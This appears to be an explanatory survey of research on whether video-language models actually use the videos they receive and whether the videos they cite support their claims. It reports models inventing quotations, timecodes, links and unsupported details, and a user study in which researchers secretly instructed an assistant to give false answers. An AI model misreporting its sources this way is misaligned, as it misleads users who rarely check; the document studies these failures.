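A model has used a video if its answer depends on what the video contains. Even when a model receives a video, it may answer from the question alone. For example, if a user asks what the cook in a pasta video adds to the boiling water, the answer "salt" will probably be right whether or not the model used the footage.

A model's own explanation is poor evidence of whether it used the video, as the tests with missing images showed. Researchers therefore alter or remove the video and check whether the model's answers change.

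### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They kept the prompts the same and did not mention that anything was missing, since telling a model to guess tends to lower its score. They then calculated a *mirage score* for each model on each benchmark:

mirage score = (accuracy without the visual input ÷ accuracy with it) × 100%

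GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro correctly without the images, or 47.9 percent. With the images it got 76.0 percent, so its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, is 63 percent. Across the six benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

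GPT-5.1's mirage score of 63 percent doesn't mean that it ignored 63 percent of the images, because it may have used an image even when it could have answered without one. The score also includes lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so a model that always needed the image would get about 25 percent right without it and have a mirage score of 33 percent. Subtracting those 25 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without the images lowers its score from 63 to 45 percent.

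Two of the six benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, use video. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, give more recent results for both, from samples of about 300 questions each:

| Benchmark | No video | One frame | 32 frames | Accuracy kept without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 56.7% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 81% |
| Video-MMMU | 56.2% | 59.2% | 70.5% | 80% |

With samples of this size, differences of a few points could be due to chance. But the 32 frames raised accuracy by only about 14 points on each benchmark, so a model with 70 percent accuracy on Video-MME could have got most of its correct answers without using the video.

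Asadi and colleagues' text-only model outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. They started with a version of Qwen2.5 with only 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. The model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. But it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark, while the radiologists presumably had not practised on them. Its score shows how much the questions and answer options reveal about the correct answers, but not that the image models relied on the same clues.

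### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called *B-Clean* for comparing models on questions that need the image. Researchers first run every model on the benchmark without images. They then delete each question that at least one model got right, and run all the models on the rest with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model to find further questions with telltale patterns.

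B-Clean, applied without its optional step to three image benchmarks, removed about three-quarters of the questions in each. On MMMU-Pro, 428 of the 1,730 questions remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy on that benchmark fell from 76.0 to 67.1 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 68.0 to 68.2 percent, which put it slightly ahead. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent.

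B-Clean also deletes questions that need the image. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 1 − (3/4)³ of the time, or 58 percent, so lucky guesses could remove more than half of these questions. On that assumption, the 428 questions that remain in MMMU-Pro would imply that about 1,000 of the original questions needed the image. This is only a rough estimate because real models don't guess so randomly, but the share of deleted questions clearly overstates how many can be answered from the text alone.

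Asadi and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions that models can answer from text alone may remain, and that the results depend on which models were included. A new model cannot simply be added to the ranking later, because nobody has removed the questions it can answer without images.

Song and colleagues ran a similar test for video on a much larger scale, auditing 115 multiple-choice benchmarks by giving models progressively more information, starting with the answer options alone. They counted a benchmark as broken when a model with restricted information came within five percentage points of the accuracy of a reference model that had the full video. Thirty-five benchmarks broke before any model had received any frames. On ExAct, a benchmark about physical skills, Claude Opus 5 answered 240 of 300 questions correctly from the options alone. In one of those questions, the correct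 option was the only one that used "participant" instead of "player".

The share of benchmarks that could be solved without any visual input rose from 19 percent of those released through 2024 to 34 percent of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers now use language models to write the questions.

They then selected 840 of the hardest questions that remained after this kind of filtering. The leading models could extract frames from these videos with software tools:

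| | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| Human volunteers | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model | 19.0% | 4.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's mirage score on this benchmark would be 24 percent, far below the 70 to 80 percent that Asadi and colleagues found for older models. The newer models are better, but the gap is probably mainly due to Song and colleagues removing the easy questions. The results are good evidence that leading models use video when a question requires it. Claude Opus 5 checked the benchmark's answers, which could favour models that interpret videos as it does, but GPT-6 Astra still came first.

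### Patterns that only movement reveals

Another approach is to make videos whose content nobody could guess. For *Time Blindness* (2025), Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues created 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black and white dots. To show a word, their software moves the dots inside the letters one way and the dots outside them the other way. A viewer can read the word while the video plays, but it vanishes when the video is paused. Other videos show objects and moving scenes. People identified 98 percent of the videos, while all the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0 percent.

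A model might score zero because it samples too few frames. People also scored 0 percent at one frame per second, which is Gemini's default, and only 59 percent at ten. Upadhyay and colleagues ruled out this explanation for GPT-4o and three small Qwen models, which still scored zero at up to 30 frames per second, but they did not test Gemini this way.

They also trained two open models on up to 1,100 such videos, without any improvement. But when they used older computer-vision software to find where the dots moved differently and drew the outlines onto the frames, GPT-4o's score rose to 59 percent. The models could recognise the shapes in still images but could not extract them from movement.

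Some models received a video and still invented an answer when asked what word it contained. One replied, "4.3, 4.5, 4.7, 4.8 seconds", and another confidently reported the word "GOOD". When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a model described black and white photographs of a cat and a building. Another model, which had also received the video, admitted that it could see only random pixels.

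Nobody seems to have published scores on this test for models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, so it is unclear whether the newest ones have improved. One question in Song and colleagues' benchmark offers a hint. It uses a reversed video of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 identified the reversed order when they could use tools. Without tools, Opus 5 chose the familiar order, as did all nine open models. A model that can run code might also be able to calculate the outlines in the dot videos.

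A model that scores zero on the dot videos may still use ordinary footage, where a single frame usually shows a great deal. Paired videos are a more realistic test. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pairs with nearly the same question text but different correct answers, and gives credit only when a model gets both right. A model that ignores the videos will tend to give the same answer twice and fail. The paper's own trained model got 58.1 percent of pairs right with the full videos, 7.4 percent with one frame and 1.1 percent with only the text.

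### Remove, swap, shuffle and mute

For almost any video, researchers can check whether a model's answers change when they remove the video, replace it with another, shuffle its frames or mute its sound. But answers can also change for other reasons. When Song and colleagues only reordered the answer options, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its choice on a median of 37 percent of questions. A fair comparison therefore also repeats each question several times with the original video.

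**Removing the video** and retesting the model shows how much the video adds to the text. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark about dementia care, six of twelve models scored highest with no frames. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83.7 percent without frames and did no better with them, but this result doesn't show whether it ignored the frames or used them and reached the same answers.

A large gain from the video doesn't necessarily mean the model is better, either. Keye-VL-8B gained the most on that benchmark, 12.5 points, but it started at 62.5 percent and so had more room to improve. Refusals can also make the video's contribution look larger than it is, because a model that properly declines to answer without a video will score close to zero.

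The answers to open-ended questions are harder to guess than those to multiple-choice questions. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about very brief events, tested six models without the videos, and they answered only 1 to 11 percent of its open-ended questions correctly. They did better on the multiple-choice questions, which supplied candidate answers.

**Swapping the video** tests whether a model's answer depends on what the video shows. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) asked about the steps in cooking videos, then replaced the videos with black ones, unrelated ones, or the same ones with their steps reordered. For the first two, the correct response was to say that the video was blank or did not show the action.

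| Correct responses | Black video | Unrelated video | Reordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 72.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9% | 19.2% | 16.0% |

Gemini usually noticed an unrelated video but rarely a black one, while GPT-5-nano did better with black videos. A model's result on one kind of swap is therefore a poor guide to its result on another. An early test in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) had also found that Gemini recognised black videos as blank only some of the time, while GPT-4 did so consistently.

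The replacement video should show a different action, because otherwise the correct answer stays the same. An obviously unrelated video is too easy a test, because a model can tell a street scene from a cooking lesson without following either video closely. A different recipe by the same cook would be a harder test.

How the user phrases the question can affect whether the model uses the video. Sethuraman and colleagues asked models whether false claims from a supposed "video expert" were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 79 percent of the claims and people rejected 90 percent, but the other ten models rejected fewer than half. In a Qwen model they examined more closely, such confident claims made the output nearly the same for a real video and for random noise. A test that swaps the video but asks only neutral questions could miss this.

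**Shuffling the frames** removes their order but keeps every image. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues completed this test, models kept a median of 96 percent of their accuracy. Models could answer most of those questions from the frames in any order. A model that uses every frame will still give the same answer about the colour of a jacket after a shuffle, so the test is useful only for questions that depend on order, such as whether someone opened or closed a door.

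A small change in score after a video's frames are shuffled is hard to interpret. In *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), which uses computer-generated videos of moving shapes and objects, shuffling lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score by 10.6 points and Gemma-4-31B's by 10.1. The smaller Gemma-4-12B's score fell by only 1.5 points, but it was just 15.4 with the frames in order, so it had little room to fall. The paper warns that a difference near zero does not prove a model ignores time. Visible clocks or timecodes can also reveal the original order.

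**Muting the sound** tests whether a model's answer depends on the audio. There is less evidence for this test, partly because Song and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need audio. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tests models on muted clips of people speaking and on the same clips with sound or a transcript. In 620 of the 900 clips, the words alone point to the wrong answer. Three models got 61 to 69 percent of these right from the muted video but often switched to a wrong answer when given the transcript, so adding a transcript can make a model use the picture less.

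Muting a video can miss a model's reliance on speech if the same words remain in subtitles or a transcript, so a tester has to remove those as well. Muting also removes speech, music and background noise together, so if the answer changes, the tester can't tell which of them mattered. Replacing only the speech would help to separate their effects.

An assistant could run some of these comparisons before it shows an answer to the user. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart scans that compares its component models' answers with those they give when the question is rephrased and when the image is removed. This reduced the system's mirage rate to zero while preserving its diagnostic accuracy. But for the pasta video, the comparison could flag "salt" as suspicious even if the model had watched the cook add it. It also requires several runs for each question, which would take a lot of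 computation for long videos.

### Describing scenes that the video leaves out

Sethuraman and colleagues also measured fabrication directly by cutting an important action out of a video and presenting the rest as complete. A model that relies on what usually happens may describe the missing action anyway. For example, if the video shows someone chopping vegetables and then serving soup, the model may report that the person cooked the vegetables.

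Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70 percent when choosing the correct sequence from four options, compared with 82 percent for people. When writing a summary, it scored 38 percent, compared with 78 percent for people. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a model look much more reliable than it is at the tasks people often use it for. The 38 percent may be somewhat too low, because the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, counted any detail missing from a reference summary as invented, even if it appeared in the video. People's score of 78 percent suggests that this standard was strict.

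Gemini detected added objects and changed colours in 91 percent of cases, but it detected shuffled frames, cuts and other disruptions of time in only 31 percent. It often described a disrupted video as a normal, continuous event.

Newer models seem to invent less. *No Place to Hide* (2026), which tests for invented content with pairs of videos that have similar backgrounds, found that a later group of models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did noticeably better than the 15 in its main comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the most accurate descriptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false positives among the leading closed models.

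GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all scored lower in Song and colleagues' benchmark when a video lasted more than ten minutes, though GPT-6 Astra's score fell the least. The models chose their answers from fixed options, so the scores don't measure how often they would invent a scene in a written summary of an hour-long recording.

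## How often do cited videos fail to support the claims made from them?

Even a model that has used a video can misreport it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello checked how often the YouTube videos cited by Gemini 2.5 Pro supported its claims. They knew of no other model at the time that could search for YouTube videos by itself and cite them in its answers. The videos did not support between 3.7 and 18.7 percent of the claims, depending on the subject and on which model did the judging.

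### From 2,109 questions to 11,943 claims

The questions came from existing public collections, with 1,000 about health, 109 about finance and markets, and 1,000 about general knowledge. The researchers told Gemini to make claims supported by YouTube videos. Each response included *grounding metadata*, a machine-readable record that links passages of the answer to the addresses of their sources. The researchers used this record to pair each claim with its video.

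The researchers dropped claims of fewer than 60 characters, claims that cited more than one video, and claims whose video details they could not retrieve. That left 7,084 medical, 779 economic and 4,080 general claims. The results therefore don't cover statements that Gemini drew from several videos.

For each video, the researchers collected the title, description and upload date, and made their own transcript with the speech recognition program Whisper. Three judge models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2) separately assessed whether this text supported the claim. The judges also received the rest of Gemini's answer, but only to work out what words like "it" referred to. Their instructions allowed simple inferences, so a video about walking in the woods could support a claim about hiking, but any number, colour or name in the claim had to appear in the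 text.

A claim passed if the support was anywhere in the video, so the audit doesn't show whether a timecode would have led a user to the right moment.

### Six ways to fail

A judge that rejected a claim had to choose one of six labels. The first two examples below come from Gemini's answers, the next two come from the judges' instructions, and the last two are invented.

| Label | What is wrong with the claim | Example |
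|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | It conflicts with the source | The answer has Hotmail's two founders working together at Apple, but in the video they met at a later employer |
| Overstated | It exaggerates certainty or scope | The answer attributes 40% of cases of an eye cancer to a mutation inherited from a parent, but the video attributes them to a faulty gene that may be inherited or acquired |
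| Unverifiable | It adds a specific detail that is not in the source | The video mentions a phone, and the answer specifies an iPhone 15 |
| Temporal mismatch | It refers to something that happened after the upload | The answer cites a 2021 video for the results of a 2024 election |
| Understated | It plays down the source | A surgeon urges an immediate operation, and the answer lists surgery as one option |
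| Emotion distortion | It misses sarcasm or tone | A reviewer sarcastically calls a broken gadget a triumph, and the answer reports praise |

The judges often disagreed about which label applied. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello reproduce five errors in full, and all three judges chose the same label for only one. In another, a video about autism gave the share of people with a certain subtype as 19 percent, but Gemini's answer gave 14 percent. That looks like a contradiction, but GPT-5.2 labelled it overstated and Grok labelled it unverifiable. The judges' verdicts that a claim lacks support are more reliable than the labels they chose to explain why.

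### Why GPT-5.2 found so many more errors

Gemini 3 Flash rejected 3.8 to 6.0 percent of the claims, depending on the subject, Grok rejected 3.7 to 6.5 percent, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2 to 18.7 percent. All three gave the same verdict on 87.7 percent of claims, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Three judges that rejected 5, 5 and 15 percent of claims at random would all agree about 77 percent of the time.

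Multiplying each judge's rejection rate by its mix of labels shows where the gap comes from. For general-knowledge questions, the shares of all claims are:

| Label | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Overstated | 0.4% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| All unsupported claims | 6.0% | 6.5% | 18.7% |

The judges had similar counts of claims that contradicted the video or added details to it. More than 85 percent of the gap between the judges comes from overstatement. GPT-5.2 rated many claims as exaggerated that the other two judges rated as fair summaries, and it did the same with medical and economic claims.

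How strict the standard should be depends on what the user needs. Under the judges' instructions, changing "might" to "is" counts as overstatement. That change may not matter much in an answer about Olympic history, but it matters a great deal if a doctor in a video said a drug might be safe in pregnancy.

The error rate per claim also understates the share of answers with an error. The general-knowledge questions produced about four usable claims each. If errors were independent, 22 percent of those answers would contain at least one unsupported claim by Gemini 3 Flash's standard, and 57 percent by GPT-5.2's. The real shares are probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

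### How well the judges matched people

Two people checked samples of the claims. Both labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8 percent of them, so people also sometimes disagree about what counts as support. One labelled 53 more, and the other labelled a separate set of 101.

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator (102 claims) | 90.2% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
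| Second annotator (101 claims) | 95.0% | 90.1% | 94.1% |

Grok was too lenient by the annotators' standards. Across both samples, it accepted 21 claims that they rejected and rejected nine that they accepted. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, mostly because it was strict about overstatement. This suggests that the rate of unsupported claims by human standards is below GPT-5.2's figure, though the second annotator agreed with GPT-5.2 almost as often as with Gemini 3 Flash.

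The samples are less informative about errors that the judges missed. Each sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected, but in the full audit it accepted about 95 percent, so even a small share of errors among the accepted claims would add many errors to the total. The second annotator found no errors among about 50 accepted claims, but a sample of that size could easily miss a true rate of a few percent. If 3 percent of the accepted claims were unsupported, the overall rate by Gemini 3 Flash's standard would rise from just under 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.

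### Claims that stray from the video's words

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also looked for properties that unsupported claims have in common. One was *noun overlap*, the share of a claim's noun phrases that appear word for word in the video's transcript, title or description, apart from differences such as singular and plural. They used logistic regression, which estimates how several properties together relate to the odds of an outcome:

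log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the judge rejects the claim, each *x* is a property of the claim or its video, and each *β* is a coefficient estimated from the data. An increase of 1 in *x* multiplies the odds of rejection by *e* to the power of *β*.

The researchers fitted nine models, one for each judge and subject. The coefficient for noun overlap ranged from about −1.6 to −3.1, so going from no overlap to full overlap multiplied the odds of rejection by 0.19 to 0.05. If a claim sharing no noun phrases with the video had a 20 percent chance of rejection, an otherwise identical claim with full overlap would have a chance of about 1 to 5 percent.

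Similarity in meaning between the claim and the closest part of the transcript had even larger coefficients, from −2.1 to −11.6. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello call it the strongest factor, but the two sets of coefficients are hard to compare because noun overlap can range from 0 to 1, while similarity scores for a claim and a video on the same topic probably cover a much narrower range. A rise of 0.1 in similarity multiplied the odds by 0.81 to 0.31.

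Ten extra words in a claim multiplied its odds of rejection by 1.3 to 2.3. Neither similarity to the video's title nor the length of the video made much consistent difference.

These are correlations, and Gemini would not necessarily become more reliable if it copied more words from its sources. For example, citing a video on the wrong topic causes both low overlap and a lack of support. Some of the relationship also follows from the definitions, because a claim is unverifiable when it contains a specific detail that the source lacks, and noun overlap measures whether the claim's nouns are in the source. The judges may also find a claim easier to confirm when its wording matches the transcript.

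A claim can reuse a video's words and still be wrong. One video mentioned Western accusations of authoritarianism against Tajikistan, but Gemini's answer used nearly the same phrase about Turkmenistan. The measured properties together also explain only a modest part of the variation in the verdicts, so they would not detect errors reliably.

### What changed when a judge could see the video

A text-only judge will reject a claim whose support is on a slide or in a demonstration. To see how much this mattered, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello drew 1,028 pairs of claims and videos, half supported and half unsupported according to the text. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the footage as well as the transcript and other details. After technical failures, 997 pairs remained.

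Gemini 3 Flash accepted 624 of these claims, or 62.6 percent, compared with the 50 percent built into the sample. The net increase of about 125 claims equals a quarter of those that had failed the text-only check. Checking transcripts alone therefore overstates the number of unsupported claims. If a quarter of Gemini 3 Flash's rejections in the full audit were also mistaken, its range would fall from 3.8–6.0 percent to about 2.9–4.5 percent.

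That correction is rough, and the researchers warn against applying the subsample's rates to all the claims. Repeating the text-only check might also have changed some verdicts, but the researchers do not report that comparison. The judge cited visual evidence as a basis for 16 percent of its decisions. It also belongs to the same family as the model under test, so both might misread a scene in the same way. Having people watch a sample of the videos would give a better estimate.

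Most of the claims that failed on the text alone still failed when the judge had the footage, so on-screen information explains only a minority of the apparent errors.

### The wrong video or a wrong report

When a claim is unsupported, Gemini may have chosen a video that does not address the point or misreported one that does. The audit's researchers had only the finished answers and citations, so they could not tell which had happened. A developer would need to improve the search in the first case and the writing of the answer in the second.

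The wording is sometimes a clue to where an unsupported claim came from. The Turkmenistan answer is so close to the transcript that Gemini probably had some of the video's text and confused two countries. But an exact percentage that appears nowhere in a video could have come from training data, another source or a guess. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suspect that many of the added details came from the model's training data.

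The supported claims don't show whether Gemini opened the videos, since some could be lucky guesses.

### Later audits leave out the videos

Gemini 2.5 Pro is several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of videos cited by a newer model. Two 2026 studies examined AI Overviews, the AI-written answers Google places above its search results, but both excluded videos from their checks.

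For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21 and collected 7,583 overviews. YouTube was the most cited site, with 5.5 percent of all citations. The researchers could not reliably scrape YouTube and other social platforms, so they checked claims only against the other cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0 percent lacked support. The pages did not mention 7.0 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 percent and conflicted with one another on 1.4 percent.

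Some of those claims may have come from the videos and posts that the researchers left out. More than half of the claims that the pages omitted or contradicted were in overviews that also cited one of these unchecked sources. If those sources supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. The true rate for this sample is probably between 5.3 and 11 percent, but it doesn't measure how faithfully Google reports videos.

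In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September and found much weaker support. An automatic classifier judged that the cited pages supported only 47.1 percent of the 12,175 statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than people, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 percent, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 percent.

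Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8 percent of claims about health. The tests were very different, so Google's answers may not have become much worse in five months. Agnoli and colleagues used long questions written to test medical chatbots, while Xu and colleagues used popular searches. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page cited in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages attached to that statement. The stricter rule is closer to what users need, since they normally open the link next to the claim.

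Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete, and those without any citations scored about as well as the rest. A claim may therefore be true even if its citation doesn't support it, but the user can't confirm it by following the link.

The two studies don't establish whether videos are less reliable sources than web pages. Both used a version of Grok 4.1 Fast as a judge, and it rejected a smaller share of claims in the video audit than in Xu and colleagues' study. But the questions, instructions and systems differed, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello don't claim that citations to video are better or worse than citations to text.

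### Research systems that write from several videos

*Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research contest in which four teams entered 16 experimental systems that write reports from collections of news videos. The contest scored citations with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of citations that are right) with recall (the share of the right videos that the report cites).

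*TRACE* (2026), which describes the entry with the best average score, reports a citation F1 of 0.447. *CRAFT* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.635 for a system that received the relevant videos instead of having to find them. Its test had only 19 questions and 92 videos with an average length of less than two minutes.

An F1 of 0.447 can reflect missing citations as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't mean that more than half the citations were wrong. A system would score 0.45 if 90 percent of its citations were right but it cited only 30 percent of the videos it should have. These scores therefore can't replace an audit of the answers that a commercial assistant gives its users.

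### How often people check the video

Unsupported claims do less harm if users catch them. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, a study of 917 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant answered nine questions over three rounds, with three YouTube videos available in each. The videos lasted under a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others. One group had only the videos, while two also had a Gemini 3 Flash assistant that could process them.

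For one of those two groups, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to give false but believable answers in the last round. More than 90 percent of its answers in that round were wrong. Participants who relied on it without watching the relevant part of the video got only about 20 percent of the questions right, around 30 percentage points below people who had neither an assistant nor watched that part. Those who had watched it lost only 5 to 9 points.

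The false answers barely affected participants' confidence, which averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a truthful assistant, a deceptive one or none.

Few participants checked what the assistant told them. The counts from the last round show how often those who asked the assistant first then watched the part of the video with the answer:

| Videos | Truthful assistant | Deceptive assistant |
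|---|---|---|
| Under one minute | 15% | 27% |
| One to five minutes | 14% | 20% |

People checked the video more often when the assistant was wrong, so some evidently became suspicious. Even then, they gave at least 73 percent of these answers without looking at the relevant part of the video, which was available on the same screen. Reliance on the assistant also grew with experience. When the videos were longer and the assistant stayed truthful, the share of questions people answered by asking only the assistant rose from 37 percent in the first round to 59 percent in the third.

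Relying on the assistant was often sensible. When it was truthful, people who skipped the video were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than those who watched, while the gap was 30 to 37 points for people without an assistant. It also saved time, especially with longer videos. But participants could not easily tell when the assistant had stopped being reliable.

People may trust an assistant less readily than the experiment suggests, because the participants were paid online workers with a reason to finish quickly, and the assistant had earned their trust by answering accurately in two earlier rounds. But checking was also unusually easy, because no video lasted more than five minutes and most of the answers in the deceptive round were wrong, which gave people several chances to notice a problem.

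Real errors are rarer and harder to notice. If one claim in 20 is unsupported, someone who checks one in five at random will find an unsupported claim only about once in every hundred claims they read. Links can also increase trust even when nobody opens them. Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral in which references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented.

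## How can one tell whether a cited source was opened at all?

Ways to check whether an assistant opened a video it cites range from looking up the link, which takes seconds, to testing the assistant with videos made for the purpose. Suppose someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The assistant links to a video and answers, "At 8:15 in 'Sharpening for Beginners', posted by Steel and Stone in 2022, the presenter says, 'Twenty degrees a side suits most Western knives.'" The assistant had run a search that returned the video's address, title, channel, date and description, but it never opened the video, and it invented the quotation and the timecode.

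### Does the link lead to the right video?

The easiest check is to follow the link and compare the video's title, channel and date with those given in the answer. Software can do this for thousands of links, but ordinary link checkers don't work on YouTube because they rely on the web server's status code. AIOSEO, which sells a link checker, warns that YouTube returns 200, the code for success, even when a video is deleted or private.

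A program therefore has to look up the video itself on YouTube. The free npm package *youtube-video-exists* checks that the video's identifier has a valid format, then queries a YouTube service that returns the title and author if the video exists. Google's YouTube API also provides the publication date and length.

A failed check doesn't prove that the model invented the link, because the owner may have deleted, hidden or renamed the video since. A successful check shows that the model got the address from somewhere rather than inventing it. A YouTube identifier has eleven characters drawn from 64 symbols, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so even if YouTube held 20 billion videos, a random identifier would match one about once in four billion tries. But an address that passes the check, as the knife citation's does, could have come from a search, the user or the training data without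 the model opening the video.

The web addresses of news articles are easier to guess. In June 2024, Nieman Lab found that ChatGPT was inventing addresses for articles from Business Insider and at least ten other publishers that had licensing deals with its maker, OpenAI. The address it gave for an investigation in The Atlantic had the right section, year and month, followed by plausible but incorrect keywords and an incorrect number. These tests are now dated, and OpenAI said at the time that it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised the publishers.

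### How often links are dead or invented

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. A Google search for any of the excerpts would have returned the original in the first three results. Across the 1,600 queries, the tools were generally bad at declining to answer when they could not do so accurately, and some fabricated links. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

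Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate invented links from pages that had disappeared. They counted a link as dead if the server returned an error or did not respond, except when it returned the code 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If they found none, they counted the link as invented. These are some of their results on 100 research questions:

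| System | All dead links | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The deep research systems run many searches and write long reports. Google's cited 113 links per question and had the highest rate of invented links, while OpenAI's had one of the lowest. For GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead link. This suggests that the models invented those addresses instead of copying them from search results, though each model had fewer than 40 dead links.

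Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge that gaps in the archive can inflate them, because some real pages that have since disappeared will count as invented. The method also works poorly for video links, because an invented YouTube address would probably return a 200 status code and count as live.

A link-checking program can help models remove most invented links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a program and let them correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell from between 5 and 16 percent to below 1 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

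Invented links also seem to be rare in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Between 1 and 2 percent of cited addresses were invented, and about 95 percent or more had appeared in the assistant's search results. YouTube was one of the most common sites in ChatGPT's and Grok's results, so most of the video links they cite are probably real.

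A citation that leads to a real paper may still not support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) found that only 0.7 percent of 4,863 citations in biomedical answers failed to lead to a paper. One judge model classified 15.9 percent of the remaining citations as leading to a paper that did not support the claim, and a second classified 10.6 percent that way. For a claim about the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine, one answer gave the identifier of an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

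Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar gap in reports by 11 leading models. At least 94 percent of each model's links worked, but only 39 to 77 percent of its citations passed a fact check against the linked page. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 tool calls instead of two, the share of its citations that passed fell from 79 to 17 percent, while more than 92 percent of the links still worked. An unsupported claim does not show that the model never opened the page, but these results show that a working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

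Access to sources seems to make citations more accurate. In *MagTrace* (2026), a study of research on magnetic materials, a model working from memory cited papers whose abstracts contradicted its claims 17 percent of the time. With search, this happened 5 to 7 percent of the time. All these papers exist, so checking the links would not have caught the errors.

### Is the timecode possible, and did anyone say the words?

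A timecode past the end of the video must be wrong. The knife video lasts 12 minutes and 40 seconds, so a timecode of 8:15 passes this check. If a model picked times at random from the first 20 minutes, about 37 percent would fall past the end of this video, but none would fall past the end of an hour-long lecture. A timecode past the end also doesn't prove that the system lacked access, since Gemini gave wrong times for recordings it had received.

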